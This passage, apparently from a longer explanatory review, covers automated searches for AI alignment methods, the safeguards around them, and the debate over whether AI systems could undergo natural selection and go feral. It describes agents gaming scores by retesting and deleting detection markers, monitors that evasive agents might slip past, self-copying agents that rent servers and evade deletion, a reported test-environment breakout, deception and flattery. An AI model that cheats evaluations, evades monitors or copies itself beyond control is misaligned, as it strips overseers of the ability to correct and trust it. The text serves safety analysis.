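The comparison favours the agents because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, whereas the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop their ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results. But the ability to make that many attempts is a real advantage of automated search, especially since Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour.

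Researchers also tested whether a model could help align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution scored 65 per cent on an alignment test covering all ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

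These are substantial results for failures that researchers can already measure. Other failures could improve, stay the same or get worse, because the search doesn't select against them directly. An unmeasured trait changes along with the score only if the two happen to be related, as with the long comments in the four-program example. The unseen benchmarks tested the same ten problems in new settings, so they don't measure whether any other problems changed.

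Chen and colleagues' check on general abilities shows how a side effect can go unnoticed. All ten of their chosen methods made models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. All ten still passed, because the check had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. The safety benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 98 per cent chance of not appearing in 200 trials. If it doesn't appear, it doesn't affect the scores, and the search can't select against it.

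### Safeguards

Isolation limits the damage that a candidate can do during the search. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a search in the real world may have to avoid trying dangerous candidates, such as a robot controller that would wreck the robot. Testing the controller in a simulation protects the robot, but the simulation can leave out whatever makes the controller fail in reality. Isolation also doesn't make the product of a search safe to release. A model that has memorized private records can reveal them after release, even if the original files stay in the isolated environment.

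Held-out evaluators use tests hidden from the search, so they catch candidates that have only adapted to the visible tests. They become less useful for this each time people use their results to choose a winner. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they used a separate set of simulated conversations for the final test. Even a hidden test can miss the same failures as the visible ones, for instance if both contain only short conversations.

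Noise in the scores is another weakness. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the cheating consisted of testing the same method again in the hope of a better score. The best of 20 noisy scores for one model is on average about 1.9 standard deviations too high. Testing the winner again on fresh examples removes this bias.

People who review a candidate's lineage can find out how it got its score, as happened with the agent that removed the markers used to detect fake tool use. This review may be manageable, since the winning programs in the EvoTrace runs had short lineages. Chen and colleagues also made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. But reviewers can miss a change that looks harmless, like the workflow that combined three answers, and nobody can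 read a change to millions of weights the way they read code.

Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can help detect misbehaviour when its actions look normal. Das and colleagues found that self-improving agents reasoned about safety differently from unchanged copies of themselves, and that a monitor based on this difference prevented some unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Chen and colleagues' monitor caught one agent calling its repeated tests "just a lottery". They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss an agent that hid its cheating more carefully.

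People can also control when updates to a continually changing agent take effect. Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may modify a model and whether the modified version may be deployed. This would stop a routine repair from replacing a shared model without anyone's approval, but the people approving it would still depend on tests. If an agent updated itself daily, testers would need about 30,000 new trials a day to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs in one in 10,000 trials. With weekly updates, they would need a seventh as many trials overall.

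## Whether AI systems could come under natural selection of their own

The safeguards in the previous section depend on people deciding which agents to copy, change and delete. If AI systems copied themselves without anyone deciding, natural selection would favour the ones that spread best, whether or not they were useful. The worry is old; Boudry and Friederich recount that in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

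### Hendrycks's argument

The modern version comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The argument of Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, since they differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's control over which systems spread, which leaves more of the outcome to natural selection.
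3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that make organisms cooperate won't make AI systems cooperate with people.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Careful developers can't prevent this by themselves, because less careful ones will build systems that outcompete theirs.

"Selfish" here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, and it need not be intentional. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear. Hendrycks imagines something similar with two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that a company has built into its daily operations. The company is more likely to remove the first, so the second stays in use and influences later designs. An agent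 told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and may earn more.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition weakens control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could inspect. Later neural networks can do far more, but people understand much less about how they work. Hendrycks expects companies to keep trading control for capability, for example by removing human checks once an agent has gone months without needing correction.

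Organisms do cooperate, of course, and Hendrycks goes through the main reasons.

| Source of cooperation | Example | Why Hendrycks doubts it would protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid favours | One animal helps another that will help it later | People would have little to offer far more capable AI systems |
| Reputation | People help those who are known to be helpful | The same |
| Kinship | A gazelle warns its herd about a lion | AI systems are kin to each other, not to people |
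| Competition between groups | A tribe whose members make sacrifices defeats other tribes | Groups of AI systems would do better without people |
| Moral reasoning | People came to care about those outside their own tribe | Moral truths may not exist or may not favour people, and AI systems might ignore them |

Under a rule proposed by the biologist William Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives can spread if rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is what the relative gains and c is what the helper loses. For full siblings r is 0.5, so the relative has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. People and AI systems have no common ancestry, so r is 0 and no gain is large enough. Between two copies of the same agent r is close to 1, so selection could favour an agent that gave up almost as much as its copy gained.

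Repaid favours currently protect people better than the table suggests, because people own the computers, electricity and money that AI systems need. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems may cooperate while they benefit from it, but doesn't expect that to last.

### Domesticated and feral

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition to show that AI systems are under selection, but his conclusion about selfishness requires blind selection, in which nobody does the selecting. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

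The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. Animals that escape and breed without human control have gone feral. Current AI systems are domesticated by this test, since developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems need not be safe. An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, and they would still be domesticated, as fighting dogs are. The example of dogs refutes the claim that selection always produces selfishness, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be docile. Whether they will be depends on what their breeders want and whether the breeders can tell if they have achieved it.

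A clever AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish. Natural selection could produce selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the developers didn't notice and select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. But barnyard grass gradually came to look like rice as farmers weeded out the plants they could recognize. An AI lineage could similarly drift towards whatever passes safety tests, although developers can also retrain a model and partly inspect its workings, while the farmers could only look at the plants.

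AI systems that escaped human control also wouldn't necessarily come under blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think that advanced systems would probably plan their own evolution, deciding which features to develop and which to remove. They ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection.

This is convincing for a single system with no rivals. If many systems plan and compete, selection can still act on the results of their plans. Suppose half the systems each plan to make two copies of themselves a month, and the other half plan to make one. If all the copies follow their parents' plans and the originals stay in use, the first group triples each month while the second doubles, so after six months the first is about 11 times as large. Nobody chose that outcome, though every system planned its own copying. Planning also shouldn't reassure people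 much, since a system that directed its own evolution would do so for its own purposes.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria of selection and control which AI systems are copied. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves and selection arises from the environment.

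Tierra, the simulated computer in which parasites evolved, is an ecosystem scenario inside a sealed environment. Müller and colleagues argue that such settings reliably produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even among very simple programs. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, gives the rabies virus as an example of manipulation without high intelligence, since it manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues therefore think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human abilities. It could also evolve faster than organisms do, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds, in describing the paper, that a language model might predict which functions it needs to spread, then find code for them.

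They don't think the breeder scenario is safe either. People bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait makes the breeder's job harder, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might make the developers' job harder. Suppose a developer has four agents and can measure how capable and how controllable each one is.

| Agent | Capability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
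| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 2.5 | 8 |

If the developer copies the two most capable agents, average capability rises to 3.5 and controllability falls to 7.5, though nobody wanted less control. If the developer first rejects every agent that scores below 8 for controllability, the parents are B and C, and average capability stays at 2.5. A competitor that skipped this check would get ahead. This assumes that more capable agents are harder to control. If the two traits were unrelated, selecting for capability would not affect controllability.

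Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape that control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a feral agent are running, and one in 10,000 is harder to find than the rest. Each search by defenders deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of the elusive ones, and the survivors multiply until there are a million again. The ratio of elusive to ordinary copies rises tenfold with each search, so after four searches about half the population is elusive.

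The centre's summary of the paper concludes that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete". The danger is real, but control in the example could work without being perfect. If the survivors could only double in number between searches, the 100 elusive copies would fall to about 20, then 4, then fewer than one, and the ordinary copies would disappear soon afterwards. Smallpox died out even though vaccination never reached everyone, because each case came to infect fewer than one other person on average. Imperfect containment can succeed if it removes copies of every variant, including any new ones that arise, faster than they can be replaced.

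### Boudry's reply and the authors' answer

Müller and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI systems are further from such a scenario than they suggest. He points out that people chose the benchmarks that determine which of the machine's agents reproduce, which makes the process a case of breeding. A version of his reply also appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and *PNAS* published a shorter commentary.

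He also doubts that more intelligent systems are harder to control. Chess programs have been far better than any grandmaster for years and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But chess programs are weak evidence, because skill at chess doesn't help a program understand its operators or get around security measures. The skills that make a good coding agent might.

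If AI systems escape, Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins. In a discussion below the essay, he describes computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment that has been running since the 1980s. Some change their own code to avoid detection, yet viruses and worms haven't taken over the internet. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down feral ones.

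The record of computer worms is reassuring about self-copying software but less so about software that evolves, because most worms hardly vary. Those that disguise their code usually do so by a method a programmer wrote, without gaining new abilities. An agent that could rewrite its own tools would have more to pass on to its copies. Boudry acknowledges that early humans were an exception to the rule about parasites and predators, since they helped drive many large animals to extinction. He argues, however, that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI systems on their side.

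In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered with *Reply to Boudry*, which invokes the precautionary principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Deception could give AI systems leverage over people, which might help the systems gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Müller and colleagues add that AI models have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes without being explicitly instructed to.

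In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may not understand the systems they select, but says this was true of all breeding until recently. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes. But the comparison leaves out the scale of a mistake. A dangerous dog can harm only the people near it, while a fault in a popular model is present in every copy at once.

Boudry argues that deception by language models differs from mimicry in nature. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more descendants because the mimicry works, so selection favours the genes for it. When a language model says something false, its future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes it. Boudry thinks such models only imitate the deceptive characters in their training data. This is a good reason not to assume that a model has selfish goals. But if models can already imitate deceivers, selection wouldn't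 have to build deception from nothing over millions of generations, and the behaviour could spread quickly if the models that deceive began to leave more copies.

Boudry objects that forgoing a technology as a precaution can also do harm. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But he agrees that people should ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides differ more about how near the danger is than about what to do.

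Some of Boudry's readers brought up a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The incident is clear evidence that containment can fail, but to evolve, the agents would also have to keep copying themselves and meet Lewontin's conditions.

### Hard cases

Anyone can download open-weight models, alter them and share the result, as developers do on Hugging Face. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because copying is easy and nobody is in charge. Companies may select for docility, but later users may select for virality or the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced most crops and breeds, and varied preferences make it less likely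 that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction.

Boudry is right that a person decides to make each copy. If everyone lost interest in a model, it would stop spreading, whereas rats would keep breeding. But this control is spread across so many people that no single person or company can stop the copying. The original developer has almost no power over what happens to the lineage, and can't recall the copies even after finding a dangerous fault.

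Hendrycks expects competition to make AI less safe, but Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, with the help of strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and is more opaque, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness.

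Air travel may be an unusually favourable example, because the people who buy the tickets are also the ones who die in a crash. Markets have done much less about harms that fall on others, such as pollution, unless governments stepped in. An AI agent that earns money for its owner by misleading strangers would likewise sell well, because the harm would not fall on the buyer.

Markets can also select for traits that no customer or company asked for. If people keep using assistants that flatter them and cancel the ones that don't, flattery will spread. Darwin called this kind of selection unconscious, and it falls between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

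**Agents that pay for their own computing.** Suppose an agent earns money online, rents a server and starts a copy of itself there, whether or not any person wants the copy. Copies persist if they earn more than they cost, so profit takes the place of a score. If the copies also differ in ways that their own copies inherit, this is an ecosystem scenario.

One of Boudry's readers doubted that a feral AI could survive, because somebody owns every processor and the AI would have to steal a lot of computing time without being noticed. An agent that could pay for computing time wouldn't have to steal it. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers can't become humanity's successors unless they replicate completely without human intervention. Agents that rent servers would still depend on people to build chips and power stations. That dependence might well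 prevent them from replacing humanity, but it wouldn't prevent them from evolving, just as viruses evolve even though they need their hosts' cells to reproduce.

Whether such agents would spread depends on how many copies each one starts, on average, before it runs out of money or somebody shuts it down. A population of 100 agents would grow to about 260 after ten generations if the average were 1.1, and shrink to about 35 if it were 0.9. Small changes in the price of computing or in the effort companies put into detection could therefore decide whether a population grows or dies out.

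Agents descended from well-behaved models would probably behave well at first. A reader of Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, adds that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, although many do go feral. If refusing to commit fraud cost agents income, however, lineages that no longer refused would gradually take over.

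| Case | Who makes the copies? | What decides which ones spread? | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A program that people can stop | Benchmarks that people chose | Breeder |
| Open-weight models | Many separate users | Each user's preferences | Breeder, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Commercial models | Companies | Sales, which can favour traits nobody wanted | Mostly breeder |
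| Agents that pay for their own computing | The agents | Whether they earn more than they cost | Ecosystem |
| Tierra | The programs | Competition inside a simulated computer | Ecosystem, in a sealed environment |

### Thresholds and lineage records

Regulators can't do much with the two scenarios unless they can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties:

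- whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as ratings, sales or evasion of controls
- whether it has access to the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud computing

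An assistant that saves memories, revises its own skills, browses the web and competes for good ratings already has four of the five properties. It lacks only autonomous replication, so that property deserves the most attention. Several of the limits that Rana and Singh want developers to meet before release concern it. They say an agent shouldn't be able to deploy itself without supervision or acquire cloud computing by itself, which would rule out the agents that rent their own servers. They also want each variant to carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. Their other requirements include isolated environments, independent logs of risky actions, and tests of whether an agent still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

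Developers would also have to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and the reward models used in training. Testers who found a fault in one agent could then use the records to identify others that might have inherited it. The proposal would work best for agents that run on a company's own servers, because a user who downloads an open-weight model can remove its signature and keep no records.

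Rana and Singh don't give numerical thresholds. Ecology might supply some, since ecologists already model when populations grow or collapse. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of AI risk from such models. The average number of copies each agent starts would also be a natural measure, but by the time anyone could measure it outside a laboratory, the agents would already be spreading.

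### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Paul Rainey, one of the biologists who made bacteria evolve back and forth between two forms, suggests that people and AI systems could become parts of a single evolving individual instead of opposing each other.

Several times in the history of life, things that used to reproduce separately came to reproduce together, and selection began to act on the whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cell, and single cells formed bodies. Biologists call these events major transitions in evolution, a term that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry made famous in a 1995 book. Müller and colleagues think evolving AI could bring about another transition, in which AI replaces or dominates humans.

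Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the parts don't need any tendency to cooperate at the start, because outside conditions can make them evolve as a unit. His laboratory grew two strains of bacteria together in 60 small wells. The strains differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours the researchers kept the 30 yellowest communities and used each one to start two new ones. Yellow communities remained after 35 rounds because selection on whole communities had overcome the green strain's faster growth. When the researchers picked the 30 at random, the green strain took over everywhere.

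Rainey imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and gives each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Children would then inherit both genes and software. If some combinations of genes and software led to more children than others, selection would act on the two together, and people and devices might come to depend on each other more with every generation.

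Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) compares this with two other routes. AI systems that never reproduce could still change which people have the most children, but this wouldn't create a new individual. AI systems that reproduce separately could form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of the complex cell did with each other. Such partners can have conflicting interests, and a lineage that arises inside an organism can also evolve to harm it. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, some cancers have become infectious and now evolve as parasites.

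The arrangement might not suit people even if it were stable. Of the two microbes that formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, also expect growing dependence to make such a transition possible. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, notes that such a combined unit wouldn't automatically have a single mind.

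Inheritance within families is probably the least likely way for natural selection of AI systems to begin. Ten human generations take about 250 years, but people replace their devices every few years. Most people also use one of a few popular models, so a child's AI system would resemble the neighbours' as much as the parents', and selection would have few differences between families to act on.

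Businesses could change faster. They already vary and compete, but they don't normally produce new businesses that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and methods of training staff were stored in an AI system that others could copy. The copy could recruit people and run a similar company elsewhere. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably. Those businesses would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI system's instructions.
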